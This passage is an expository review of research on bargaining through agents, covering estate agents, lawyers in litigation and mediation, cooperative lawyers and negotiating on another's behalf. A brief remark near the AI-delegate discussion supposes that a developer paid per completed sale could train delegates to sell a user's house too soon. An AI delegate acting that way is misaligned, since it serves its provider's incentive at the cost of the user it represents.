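A fee for continuing a dispute even widens the bargaining zone. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant both expect a court to award $100,000, and each would pay a lawyer $15,000 for the trial. The plaintiff is better off with any settlement above $85,000, and the defendant with any settlement below $115,000. The zone is $30,000 wide because settling saves both lawyers' trial fees. Hourly fees therefore give the client a good reason to settle, although the lawyer would earn more from a trial.

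### What the agent knows

Agents also pass information between the two sides. Valley, Blount and colleagues called them "information brokers" in the title of a 1992 article. An agent who knows that the owner would accept $200,000 and the buyer would pay $210,000 can see that a deal is possible and how large a commission the two sides could pay and still agree. An agent who knows only one figure can still affect the price by revealing it. If he wants a quick sale, he might hint to the buyer that the owner will take $200,000.

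Curran and Schrag, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, compare markets in which agents tell sellers the most buyers would pay with markets in which agents keep it confidential. A seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for, say, $209,000 and be fairly sure of a sale, while one who doesn't know it might ask for $215,000 and lose the buyer. In their model, either arrangement can produce larger total gains, depending on how long people expect to spend in the market. An arrangement that avoids some impasses may still be worse overall if it makes people search for longer.

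An agent may also know more than the principal about how much of a burden a deal would be. The manager of a company's division, for example, knows better than head office how much a new contract would strain the division, but may also be more or less eager than head office to sign it. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models negotiations through such an agent and shows that they can lead to immediate agreement or to wasteful delay. When there is delay, some agents accept at the start and the rest settle gradually, as the other side learns from each refusal that an agreement would be burdensome. The model doesn't show how often an agent's private knowledge causes delay.

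### Limits that leave no room for a deal

People who bargain face to face in the laboratory usually reach a deal when one is possible, but negotiations in the real world often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, argue that the difference arises because agents do most real-world bargaining.

*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment that compared bargaining through agents with bargaining face to face. Neither side knew what the deal was worth to the other. Principals who used agents could set a binding price limit and had two minutes to discuss strategy with their agent in private before the agent bargained. Negotiations ended in impasse 6 per cent of the time when principals bargained face to face and roughly 15 per cent of the time when they used agents.

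Agents on a commission and agents on a fixed fee reached impasse at surprisingly similar rates. Principals set tighter limits for agents on a fixed fee, because those agents gain nothing from a better price. These limits were the main cause of impasse. Perhaps the rates were similar because agents on a fixed fee conceded more easily within the tighter limits.

Sensible limits can prevent a deal. The owner of the house, afraid her agent will give in too soon, tells him to accept nothing under $206,000. The buyer has the same worry and tells his agent to pay no more than $204,000. The agents can't agree, although the bargaining zone is $10,000. If the principals had been in the room, one of them might have conceded the remaining $2,000.

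A principal may even be right to set a limit that will sometimes prevent a good deal. Suppose the owner thinks a buyer's limit is equally likely to be $210,000 or $204,000, and that he will pay any minimum she sets within that limit. With a minimum of $203,000, she always sells and gains $3,000 over her reservation value. With a minimum of $208,000, she sells only half the time but gains $8,000 when she does, an average of $4,000. The higher minimum is better for her, even though half of these negotiations end in a harmful impasse. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* reaches a related conclusion with a formal model, in which a seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying a commission above it, if her contract with the agent can commit her.

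Principals may also exaggerate their limits because agents treat a limit as a suggestion. The 2022 ultimatum-game study recruited participants online, 40 for each of eight versions of the game. The player proposing a split could give an agent a fixed offer, a suggestion, a maximum or a minimum. The agents had no stake in the outcome. When a maximum or minimum left them room to choose, they treated it much like a suggestion. If an owner truthfully tells her agent that she would accept $200,000, he may therefore move towards that figure. She could give him a target as well as a limit, though the study did not test whether that would help.

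Another remedy is to let agents ask for new instructions. In one version of Schotter and colleagues' experiment, principals and agents could consult four times instead of once, and the side with an agent got a larger share. But consulting takes time. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Ghosh in which negotiators under time pressure received the other side's offers either immediately or after 45 seconds. Negotiations ended in impasse 46 per cent of the time with the delay and 14 per cent without it. An agent who has to ring the owner before every reply could also make impasse more likely when a deadline is close.

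Schotter and colleagues' experiment shows that agents can cause impasses, but agents probably explain only part of the difference in impasse rates between the laboratory and the real world. Of 25 million negotiations on eBay, 55 per cent ended without a deal, even though most people who haggle there presumably do so for themselves. We don't know how many of those negotiations had a price that both sides would have accepted.

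How researchers design exercises is also part of the explanation. Schweinsberg and colleagues searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 words suggesting agreement and 232 suggesting impasse. In one popular exercise, the parties share $18 million if they agree. If they don't, the seller loses six months and the buyer loses $12.5 million. Students usually reach a deal, which is unsurprising when they have so much to gain from one.

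### Why some agents make harsher offers than others

Experiments with the ultimatum game have produced conflicting results on whether agents make tougher offers than their principals would. A refusal in this game leaves both players with nothing, so a harsh offer risks an impasse. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in *Strategic Delegation* that proposers got a larger share when they used an agent, whether they had to use one or chose to. But Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* that when principals had to hire an agent from a competitive market, the agents' offers were significantly more generous than those principals made themselves.

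Choy and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the responder's power to refuse and to the contract between principal and agent. The importance of refusal is clearest in an experiment by Hamman and colleagues, in which principals hired agents to decide how much money to give a recipient who could not refuse. The agents received a fixed fee for each transaction. At first they made little difference, but over time principals hired the agents who gave away the least, and recipients got less and less. In the ultimatum game, an agent who competes for clients by being harsh may get them nothing, because the responder can reject the offer.

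The contract then determines how much of this risk the agent wants to take. Suppose the players are dividing $100, and the responder would certainly accept $50 but has only an 80 per cent chance of accepting $30. The principal does better on average by offering $30, because an 80 per cent chance of keeping $70 is worth $56. Different contracts give the agent different preferences:

| The agent earns | The agent's best offer | Compared with the principal |
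|---|---|---|
| $5 if there is a deal | $50 | Too generous |
| A tenth of what the principal keeps | $30 | The same |
| $10 if the principal keeps at least $80, otherwise nothing | $20 | Too harsh |

The last agent prefers to offer $20 even if the responder would refuse it half the time, which leaves the principal with only $40 on average. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, principals set the agent's pay for each offer, so they could reward toughness directly.

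Whether the other side knows about the contract can also matter. A responder who knows that the agent has nothing to gain from a generous offer has less reason to hold out for one, just as Schelling's seller has less reason to hold out once he knows about the buyer's bet. But commitment doesn't explain why Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers did better, because the proposer in an ultimatum game already makes a final offer. Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that the agent must have helped in some other way.

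People may be less willing to punish a principal for an offer that an agent made, or they may not want to punish the agent too. The 2022 study found little support for the first explanation. The lowest offer that responders would accept was about the same whether the agent could choose the offer or merely passed it on. The study couldn't test the second because its agents had no stake in the outcome.

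Fershtman and Gneezy also gave responders an agent. When proposers could not observe how the responder had delegated the decision, the responder got a smaller share, because proposers expected the agent to be more willing to accept a low offer. Similarly, a client may gain little by privately telling a lawyer to refuse low offers if the other side assumes the lawyer wants to settle, as with the concealed instructions Schelling describes.

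### Estate agents who sell too soon

The experiments mostly paid agents small sums for a few minutes of bargaining. Estate agents earn their living from commissions, and they sometimes sell their own homes, so researchers can compare those sales with the ones they handle for clients. An agent has the same expertise in both cases, but she keeps the whole gain from a better price when the house is her own.

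Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for observable differences. On a $200,000 house, that is an extra $7,400 for the seller, but an agent who personally receives 1.5 per cent of the price would earn only $111 of it and might have to spend another week and a half on showings and phone calls. Levitt and Syverson conclude that agents have an incentive to convince clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

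Some of the difference may arise because agents keep their houses in better condition, in ways that sales records don't show, or because they are better at choosing when to move. But we would expect both a higher price and a longer wait if agents were more patient when selling their own houses.

This is consistent with Bazerman and colleagues' finding that agents raise prices. They compared sales through agents with sales without them, whereas Levitt and Syverson compared agents working for clients with agents working for themselves. An agent may sell a house for more than its inexperienced owner would, but for less than the agent could have obtained. The same commission can cause too many impasses and too many hasty sales, because it rules out some deals by raising the price the owner needs and makes the agent eager to close the rest.

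### Lawyers and failed settlement talks

Lawyers have a reputation for making disputes worse, and the results of failed settlement talks seem at first to support it. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) examined 2,054 California cases in which the parties rejected each other's offers and went to trial or arbitration. They recorded a "decision error" whenever a party's result was no better than the other side's last offer.

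Plaintiffs made such an error in 61.2 per cent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants did so in 24.3 per cent, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. Neither side erred in 14.5 per cent of cases. Three earlier studies had found similar error rates.

However, these errors are visible only in hindsight. Suppose a plaintiff rejects $50,000 because she has a 40 per cent chance of winning $200,000 at trial. She would win $80,000 on average, so she is right to refuse unless the trial is very expensive or she can't afford the risk. Yet 60 per cent of plaintiffs in her position would lose and be counted as having made an error. The definition even includes plaintiffs who were offered nothing and won nothing.

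Judging by the study's figures, many refusals seem to have been reasonable. Across all the cases, the average award works out at about $536,000, while defendants' last offers averaged about $112,000 and plaintiffs' last demands about $667,000. Before legal costs, then, each side as a group did better in court than it would have by accepting the other's last proposal. But the two sides probably missed many settlements in between. If they had settled for the average award, they would have done as well on average and saved the cost of going to court.

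All the parties in the study had lawyers, so it can show whether some kinds of lawyer did worse than others, but not whether people without lawyers would have settled more often. Kiser and colleagues examined 72 variables and found that the circumstances of a case predicted errors better than the lawyers' characteristics did. Their final model left out lawyers' experience, firm size and law school rank.

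Kiser and colleagues observe that plaintiffs tended to err more often in types of case where lawyers commonly work for a share of the award. The error rate was 81 per cent for medical malpractice, where such contingency fees are common, and 44 per cent for contract disputes, where they are not. But malpractice plaintiffs also lost about 80 per cent of their cases, and almost everyone who wins nothing counts as having made an error, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of fees.

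Overconfidence may better explain some of the errors. Kiser and colleagues cite a study in which lawyers working for contingency fees were as confident as other lawyers but won only 42 per cent of their cases, against 56 per cent for the whole sample. In general, lawyers' predictions of whether they would win were hardly better than chance. A lawyer who overrates a case will advise the client to refuse offers the client should take, even if the lawyer has no selfish reason to go to trial.

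Lawyers may also want something other than the best financial result. According to the mediator Jeff Trueman, some lawyers who did worse at trial than they would have by settling would try the same cases again, because they define success differently. That is no problem if their clients agree. When Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers for one of the earlier studies, only three mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for going to trial. These answers give little support to the idea that lawyers often go to trial for its own sake, though lawyers might be reluctant to admit that a trial served their own reputation.

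### Lawyers in mediation and the problem of selection

Mediation allows a more direct comparison, because some people bring a lawyer and others don't. Poitras, Stimec and Roberge (2010), in *The negative impact of attorneys on workplace mediation outcomes*, studied professionally mediated workplace disputes in Québec. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Definition of Mediation and the Mediation Process*, mediations with lawyers were just as likely to settle as those without, and they did not take significantly longer.

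A research review summarized in Disputing's *Representation in Mediation* also found few consistent differences between people with and without representatives. According to the review, the research is too limited to show whether lawyers are particularly helpful or harmful. Settlement was related to how the lawyers behaved, so an average across all lawyers may hide differences between cooperative and combative ones. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* contrasts the usual view that lawyers prolong conflict with the possibility that lawyers who expect to meet again find it easier to cooperate than their clients would.

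Lawyers may simply attend the disputes that are hardest to settle, as with the high-stakes mediations that Sternlight mentions. Imagine 100 easy disputes, of which 90 per cent settle, and 100 hard ones, of which 50 per cent settle. Lawyers attend 20 of the easy disputes and 80 of the hard ones, and make no difference to either rate. Then 58 of the 100 disputes with lawyers settle (18 easy and 40 hard), compared with 82 of the 100 without lawyers (72 easy and 10 hard). Lawyers would seem to prevent settlements even though they had no effect.

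Researchers can correct for this by comparing disputes of the same difficulty, but only if they can measure difficulty. The Québec results may understate how much lawyers helped, since lawyers may have taken part in harder disputes and still settled as many. But people may also bring a lawyer because they are serious about settling and want someone to check the terms, which would make lawyers look more helpful than they are.

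Selection also affects Kiser and colleagues' study, because it includes only cases that did not settle. In California, a party who rejects a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. When only the plaintiff had made such an offer, defendants erred in 46.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22.4 per cent when neither side had. Kiser and colleagues suspect that the threat of a penalty encourages people to gamble. But the data exclude defendants whom the threat persuaded to settle, and those who remain may already have been inclined to gamble.

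### What kind of agent is likely to settle

The evidence is strongest that rigid limits and fees that depend on a deal raise the risk of impasse, because there is a clear structural reason for each effect and the experimental results agree. But fees paid only if there is a deal also encourage agents to settle too easily. The average effect of using an agent therefore means little. A lawyer who can ring the client and charges the same whatever happens may cause fewer impasses than an estate agent with a fixed minimum price and a 6 per cent commission, even if the estate agent is much keener to close.

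An AI delegate that costs $20 would nearly solve the problem of fees. The owner of the house would need only $200,020, so she could accept an offer that would be too low if she owed a 6 per cent commission. But if she pays the $20 whatever the price, her delegate is like the fixed-fee agents in Schotter and colleagues' study. Principals set tighter limits for those agents because they did not trust them to bargain hard. Users who distrust their AI delegates may also set tighter limits and lose good deals, unless the delegate checks with them before walking away.

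How the developer charges for the delegate also matters. A company that earns a percentage of every completed sale has a reason to train its delegates to close deals quickly, so even a delegate with no interest in money could sell its user's house too soon.

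## Lawyers' reputations for cooperation as a way out of costly litigation

An agent's own interests can also help the principal. A lawyer who will face the same opponents next year wants them to trust her, and her client can benefit from that trust even in a one-time dispute. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argue that clients can use such a lawyer to make a promise to cooperate that nobody would believe from the clients themselves.

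### Why two clients end up fighting

The argument begins with a lawsuit without lawyers, in which Able and Baker disagree about how to divide $100. Each has some information that would help the other. Before a judge decides, each can either disclose everything or hide whatever is unfavourable. If one side hides information, the other has to spend $15 to uncover part of it.

If both disclose, the judge gives them $50 each. If both hide, the judge still divides the money equally, but each has spent $15 and is left with $35. If only Able hides, the judge sees more of Baker's weaknesses than of Able's and awards Able $70. Baker gets $30 and has spent $15 of it. In the table, Able's payoff comes first:

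| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | $50, $50 | $15, $70 |
| **Able hides** | $70, $15 | $35, $35 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both hide what they can and end up with $35 each.

The two sides can't easily solve this problem with a contract, because a promise to conduct a lawsuit cooperatively is hard to enforce. A judge deciding whether one side withheld something important doesn't know what is in that side's files. The many stages of a lawsuit don't do much to encourage cooperation either, because both sides can see roughly when it will end, and neither has a reason to cooperate in the last stage. They therefore lose nothing by being hostile in the stage before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first stage.

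Some lawsuits don't have these payoffs. In the 1970s, a defendant who lost a contract case in New York owed at most 6 per cent interest for the time the case had taken, while market rates rose from 10.5 per cent at the end of 1974 to 21.5 per cent at the end of 1980. At a market rate of 16 per cent, someone who owed $1 million gained about $100,000 for each year of delay. Such a defendant prefers a long, hostile lawsuit, so a lawyer known for cooperation is no use to either side.

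### How the choice of a lawyer becomes a commitment

Now suppose Able and Baker both need lawyers. Some lawyers are known to cooperate by disclosing everything, while others, whom Gilson and Mnookin call gladiators, hide what they can. Each client announces a choice before the case begins. A client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can then switch to a gladiator at no cost if the other side has hired one. Neither client can switch once the case begins.

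Under these rules, Able can safely choose a cooperative lawyer. If Baker does the same, Able gets $50. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able switches and gets $35, the same as if she had started with a gladiator. She can't get $70 by starting with a gladiator, because Baker would then switch too. The only possible results are $50 each and $35 each, and both clients prefer $50.

Real lawsuits fit these rules fairly well. The plaintiff's lawyer is named on the complaint that starts the case, and the defendant needs a lawyer to answer it. Changing lawyers is cheap at that point but becomes expensive later, because the client has to pay a second lawyer to learn what the first already knows.

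But Able could tell her cooperative lawyer to hide a damaging document halfway through the case. If Baker's lawyer kept disclosing everything, Able would get $70 instead of $50, so she could offer her lawyer up to $20 to do it. The lawyer will refuse if a reputation for cooperation is worth more than $20.

A lawyer's reputation for cooperation can be worth more than she would gain by ruining it, because clients will pay for it. Each client gains $15 when both sides cooperate, so suppose that each pays a cooperative lawyer $3 extra. A lawyer who expects ten more cases would lose $30 by ruining her reputation, so she should refuse to do it for $20. One who plans to retire after five more cases would lose only $15 and might accept. On this account, lawyers cooperate because of the incentive, which should weaken as they near retirement. Gilson and Mnookin doubt that retirement matters much in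 practice, because people who have cooperated all their lives come to see themselves as cooperative and don't easily give that up.

The other side also has to notice the defection. If the lawyer with ten cases left has only an even chance of getting caught, her expected loss falls to $15 and the bribe is tempting again. The opposing lawyer knows the facts of the case, so she will often recognize a change in behaviour that a judge could not, and she doesn't have to prove it in court. She only has to tell other cooperative lawyers, who will treat the offender as a gladiator from then on. The offender loses nothing if the opposing lawyer tells nobody or the others soon forget.

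Thomas Schelling pointed out a further problem to Gilson and Mnookin. An inexperienced client relies on her own lawyer to tell her whether the other side has hired a gladiator, and a cooperative lawyer who tells her it has will lose her as a client. Gilson and Mnookin reply that a client who ends up with $15 will realize that her lawyer misled her, and the lawyer's reputation will suffer. That may be true of a company that is often in court, but someone who sues once in her life may not know that she could have got $35.

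Professional rules can also weaken a lawyer's commitment to cooperate. The American rules that Gilson and Mnookin examined gave clients strong authority over legal tactics and limited a lawyer's right to withdraw, so a lawyer told to withhold a document might be unable to refuse or withdraw. One lawyer in this position warned his opponent by saying "en garde", which protected his reputation but arguably revealed his client's plans. Gilson and Mnookin propose letting clients agree at the outset that the lawyer may withdraw if lawyer and client later disagree about tactics. Like the buyer's bet in Schelling's essay, the agreement helps the client by ruling out something she might later want to do.

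### An experiment on choosing agents

In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997), Rachel Croson and Robert Mnookin tested the clients' part of the argument. They asked 86 students at Harvard Law School to choose an agent who would play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's agent. Students earned $5 each if both agents always cooperated and $3 each if neither ever did. If one agent always cooperated and the other never did, the cooperative agent's student earned $1 and the other student earned $7.

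Agent A always cooperated and agent B never did. Agent C played whatever mixture of moves the student wrote down in advance. Forty students had to keep the agent they chose. The other 46 could choose again if they had chosen agent A and were facing B or C.

Seven of the 40 students who could not switch chose the cooperative agent (17.5 per cent), compared with 35 of the 46 who had the switching rule (76.1 per cent). If the cooperative moves that students assigned to agent C are also counted, 39.0 per cent of moves were cooperative without the rule and 80.4 per cent with it.

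The figure of 80.4 per cent must refer to the students' first choices, because the numbers don't add up otherwise. Nine of the students who chose agent A were facing B or C, and all nine switched, six to B and three to C. After these switches, about 64 per cent of moves were cooperative, which is still a large improvement, and 13 of the 23 pairs cooperated in every round.

Both groups used agents, so the improvement came from the switching rule and not from having an agent. The agents only carried out fixed moves, so they had no reputations to protect and could not take bribes. The experiment therefore shows that many clients will choose cooperation if they know how each agent will behave and can back out in time, but not whether real lawyers would resist a client who wanted to defect. The clients' part of the argument should hold for AI delegates if both sides can predict their behaviour,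 whether from the model's reputation, its provider's reputation or something else.

### Lawyers who meet again

If the argument is right, lawyers who often face each other should resolve disputes more easily. In *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?*, Johnston and Waldfogel (2002) examined about 2,000 civil cases filed in 1994 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Opposing clients seldom met in more than one case, but their lawyers often did. Cases ended sooner and were more likely to settle when the two lawyers faced each other repeatedly. Johnston and Waldfogel controlled for how quickly each lawyer usually worked, so the difference does not arise just because fast lawyers handle more cases.

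We would expect a quick settlement from two lawyers who trust each other, but also from two who don't press each other very hard or who keep meeting because they both handle routine cases.

In *How Eviction Court Governs*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) analysed 26,259 Philadelphia eviction cases in which the landlord and the tenant both had a named lawyer. In 58.2 per cent of them, the two lawyers had faced each other within the previous 12 months. When they had not, 17.9 per cent of cases ended in default, usually because one side failed to appear, and 52.9 per cent ended in an agreement. When they had met at least six times, 9.7 per cent ended in default and 72.1 per cent in an agreement.

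However, as agreements increased, the share of cases in which officials served a writ allowing the tenant's removal also rose, from 17.8 to 26.3 per cent. A case can settle and still end with the tenant losing the home, because some agreements commit the tenant to a payment plan or state what will trigger a lockout.

Familiarity between the lawyers may explain little of this. The differences between pairs shrank sharply when Papamichalis and Ruane controlled for the judge and the individual lawyers, so some lawyers may settle more often with everyone. Johnston and Waldfogel still found an effect after controlling for lawyers' usual speed, but neither study randomly assigned lawyers to cases.

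Interviews with divorce lawyers in California provide more direct evidence that lawyers have such reputations and that clients use them. Mnookin discussed cooperation with 20 specialists at a retreat, and five members of a professional academy were then interviewed in depth. They all knew one another and agreed about which members were cooperative and which were gladiators. Cooperative lawyers exchanged financial documents informally and seldom insisted on sworn testimony before trial. Several turned away clients who wanted a fight, and one said he sent anyone "hell bent upon hiring an advocate to disembowel the adverse party" elsewhere.

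The sample is tiny, and most lawyers probably like to think of themselves as reasonable. But one of the gladiators largely agreed with his critics, saying that he liked to try cases and come up with new legal arguments.

### When hiring any lawyer is the hostile choice

Gilson and Mnookin assume that both sides must have a lawyer. When people can manage without one, hiring a lawyer may itself be the hostile move. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied 814 pay disputes between public employers in New Jersey and their workers, mainly police officers, from 1978 to 1995. The disputes went to final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a pay rise and the arbitrator has to choose one of the two proposals. The employer won this often:

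| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer has no lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer has a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

The employer's chances of winning were about the same whether both sides had lawyers or neither did. But either side did much better when only it had a lawyer.

After controlling for what the two sides proposed, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimated that a union's lawyer raised the pay increase an arbitrator would consider reasonable by 2.1 percentage points, and an employer's lawyer lowered it by 2.5. An extra 1 per cent was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over the years. Legal fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer, so a lawyer was worth the fee even for a group of five to ten officers. But if both sides hired one, they could spend $20,000 between them and expect roughly the same award as if neither had.

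In 1978, both sides had lawyers in 30 per cent of cases. By the end of the period, each side used one about 90 per cent of the time. Employers who had been through arbitration before were more likely to hire a lawyer. They did so 57 per cent of the time in their first case and 68 per cent of the time after four or more. They may have learned from experience that going without one put them at a disadvantage.

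This result is discouraging for cooperation in general, because a town and its police union have to deal with each other for decades. Unlike Able and Baker, they could have punished a hostile move in the next pay round, but they still failed to keep lawyers out.

Employers' lawyers did some good at first. Until 1983, the two sides' proposals were about 0.6 percentage points closer together when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests that lawyers talked employers out of unrealistic offers. The effect then disappeared, and unions' lawyers never had a detectable one.

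Ashenfelter and colleagues report similar patterns in disputes over dismissals, child custody and civil claims. In Pittsburgh, arbitrators awarded plaintiffs 60 per cent of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65 per cent when both did. When only the defendant had one, plaintiffs got 24 per cent.

If the plaintiff's lawyer takes a third of the award, the plaintiff keeps about 43 per cent of the claim when both sides have lawyers, compared with 60 per cent when neither does. When only the plaintiff has a lawyer, the plaintiff wins 82 per cent of the claim but keeps 55 per cent. These plaintiffs seem to need lawyers mainly for protection against defendants who have them. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also gain from hiring a lawyer when the defendant had none.

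Nobody assigned lawyers at random in these disputes, so lawyers may look more effective than they are if they tend to take the stronger cases. In custody disputes, fathers who hire a lawyer may also be more eager to have the child live with them. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this is less of a problem for pay disputes, because a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They also cite experiments in which people randomly offered a lawyer tended to do better.

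### How both arguments can be right

Gilson and Mnookin responded to an early version of the New Jersey study by arguing that nobody needs to face a lawyer without one of their own if each side can see whether the other has hired a lawyer and can hire one in reply. Both sides could start without lawyers and require early notice from anyone who hires one. The same rule made cooperation safe for Able and Baker.

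The later study gives a reason this might fail. Arbitration usually takes several months and often a year or more, with a series of hearings, so a lawyer who starts earlier has longer to work on the case. A side that hires a lawyer only after the other side has done so is therefore still at a disadvantage. Ashenfelter and colleagues did not know when the parties hired their lawyers, so they could not measure this disadvantage. But if it was substantial, parties in New Jersey lacked the ability to switch without a disadvantage that Gilson and Mnookin's argument requires.

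New Jersey's lawyers also had much less to gain by cooperating than Able and Baker's lawyers did. They were arguing about a single number in front of an arbitrator, whereas Able and Baker's lawyers can save money by sharing information.

Suppose each lawyer in Able and Baker's dispute charges $5. Each client keeps $45 if both lawyers are cooperative and $30 if both are gladiators. Without lawyers, each client would have $35 if they fought and $50 if they managed to cooperate. Hiring cooperative lawyers therefore leaves each client $10 better off if they would otherwise have fought, but $5 worse off if they would have cooperated anyway.

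The New Jersey figures don't show which kind of lawyer the parties hired. They also leave out every dispute that settled before the arbitrator had to decide, so if some lawyers were good at reaching agreements, their successes are missing from the data.

### Large cities, dominant clients and large firms

It is hard for a lawyer to build a reputation among lawyers she rarely meets. If she has 30 cases a year, each against one opposing lawyer, she will face each of the others about once every two years in a community of about 60 lawyers, but only about once a century in a community of 3,000. Gilson and Mnookin think this kind of growth in the legal community helps explain why American commercial litigation became more hostile. The largest law firm grew from 169 lawyers in 1968 to 1,662 in 1993.

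Lawyers who don't know each other are also more likely to misread each other. Many lawyers describe their approach as tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other side did last. Tit-for-tat won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which each player could see exactly what the other had done. In a later tournament, where players sometimes mistook one move for another, tit-for-tat came eighth out of 13. A lawyer who mistakes a legitimate objection for obstruction will retaliate, the other will retaliate in turn, and each will believe the other started it.

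But a large city can contain small legal communities. In the average Philadelphia eviction case with lawyers on both sides, the two lawyers had faced each other about seven times in the past year. Chicago lawyers who regularly worked in the same field reported less obstruction among themselves than in cases with outsiders. Local custom seems to matter as well as size. Gilson and Mnookin heard that divorce lawyers were more adversarial in New York and Los Angeles than in San Francisco, but also that some Californian communities were more adversarial than much larger ones.

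Dominant clients are a more serious problem. Defecting in a dispute over $1 million might gain the client $200,000, compared with $20 in a similar dispute over $100, and the client can offer the lawyer part of the gain. A major client can also threaten to take its other business elsewhere. Gilson and Mnookin mention a law firm that reportedly earned 60 to 70 per cent of its revenue from the leasing company OPM. The firm failed to discover OPM's fraud and was accused of taking part in it. An opponent who knows that a lawyer depends this heavily on one client has little reason to rely on the lawyer's reputation. Divorce lawyers usually have many smaller clients, so they can more easily refuse a client who wants to defect.

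A large firm should be able to resist client pressure better than a lawyer working alone. It has more clients, its reputation outlasts any one lawyer's career, and its lawyers have a reason to monitor each other because one lawyer's misconduct can damage them all. However, this protection depends on how the firm pays its lawyers. A client that provides 1 per cent of the firm's revenue may provide half of the handling partner's work. If partners are paid by the hours they bill, that partner gains most of the benefit from pleasing the client, while the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation.

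Hourly billing can also give the lawyers on both sides an interest in prolonging the litigation. Neither lawyer is then likely to tell their client that the other is being unreasonable for no good reason, even though clients depend on their lawyers to notice this.

When Gilson and Mnookin wrote, the leading firms in commercial litigation had no clear reputation for cooperation or hostility. Such firms handle both cooperative and hostile cases, so an outsider who sees a lawyer being aggressive can't tell whether the cause is the lawyer or the case. Gilson and Mnookin suggest setting up firms that accept only cooperative work. If the other side turned hostile, the cooperative firm would bring in a separate firm to fight the case. Because the cooperative firm would earn nothing from the fight, other lawyers would have good reason to believe the firm hadn't started it.

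## Asking for more on someone else's behalf than for oneself

Advocacy assertiveness is how much more a person demands for someone else than for themselves. Fees and reputation give a lawyer reasons to bargain differently for a client than for herself, but an agent with no fee or reputation at stake may still do so. Suppose Karim sells Marta's bicycle for no commission while she is abroad. She will be happy with anything over the shop's €200 and won't ask how the sale went. If Karim opens at €265 but would have opened at €250 for his own bicycle, his advocacy assertiveness is €15.

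This differs from the toughness of accountable agents because Karim doesn't expect anyone to watch or judge him. Agents can also push less hard for others than for themselves. The estate agents Levitt and Syverson studied, for example, held out longer when selling their own houses than when selling their clients'.

Researchers can't easily have one person sell the same thing twice, so they assign some people to bargain for themselves and others to bargain for someone else, then compare the two groups' averages. The best-known experiments are about pay, and their main finding is about women.

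### Two experiments on pay

For *Constraints and Triggers*, Bowles, Babcock and McGinn (2005) asked a large group of executives to negotiate the pay of an internal candidate for a new management job. Half played the candidate and half played the candidate's mentor. Nobody received information about what such a job usually paid. In *When Does Gender Matter in Negotiation?*, Pradel, Bowles and McGinn (2005) report that women playing the mentor got 18 per cent more than women playing the candidate. Men got about the same in both roles, and no more than the women got as candidates.

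These women therefore did as well as men when negotiating for themselves and better than men when negotiating for someone else. The women and men had similar salary expectations beforehand.

In a further experiment, Bowles and colleagues found that whether women negotiated for themselves or for someone else made less difference to their results when the economic structure of the negotiation was clearer. They had earlier found a similar pattern among graduating MBA students: men and women accepted similar pay in industries with well-known starting salaries, such as consulting and investment banking, but men's salaries were about $10,000 higher in industries without clear standards. When people don't know what is normal, they seem to rely more on ideas about how men and women ought to behave.

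The executives faced live opponents, so the result doesn't prove that the women asked for more. The other side may have conceded more readily to a mentor. Opponents do respond to who is asking. *Psychological Perspectives on Gender in Negotiation* (Bowles, 2012) describes two ultimatum-game studies in which people offered more money to men than to women.

Amanatullah and Morris (2010) avoided this problem in *Negotiating gender roles* by using a computer program as the opponent. Photographs and voice messages helped convince participants that they were discussing a starting salary with another person. The experimenters randomly assigned them to negotiate for themselves or for a friend. Women negotiating for themselves asked for an average of $7,000 less than men, according to Michigan Public (2014), but women negotiating for a friend asked for as much as men did. Columbia Business School's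 *Role of Gender in Workplace Negotiations* (2011) adds that women negotiating for themselves gave away nearly 20 per cent of the salary's total value in the first round, although they had aimed as high as everyone else. Men again negotiated no differently for a friend than for themselves.

People often cite the two experiments together, but their results differ. When representing someone else, Amanatullah and Morris's women caught up with the men, while the female executives in the other experiment did better than the male executives. An explanation of why women hold back when negotiating for themselves can account for the first result, but not fully for the second.

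### The expected penalty for asking

Amanatullah and Morris argue that women hold back because they expect people to dislike them for pushing for more. Many people still expect women to put others first, so a woman who demands more money for herself may seem selfish, even though she would seem caring if she made the same demand for a friend. Men don't face this expectation, so they can ask freely for themselves or for others.

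To test the explanation, Amanatullah and Morris asked participants before the negotiation how much they could request without bad social consequences. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for checking whether one difference can account for another, and found that expected social penalties accounted for the way gender and role combined to affect bargaining.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers measured the expectations instead of assigning them. Someone who thinks the job pays badly will probably ask for less and also give a lower estimate of how much she could ask for before causing offence, even if she isn't worried about offending anyone.

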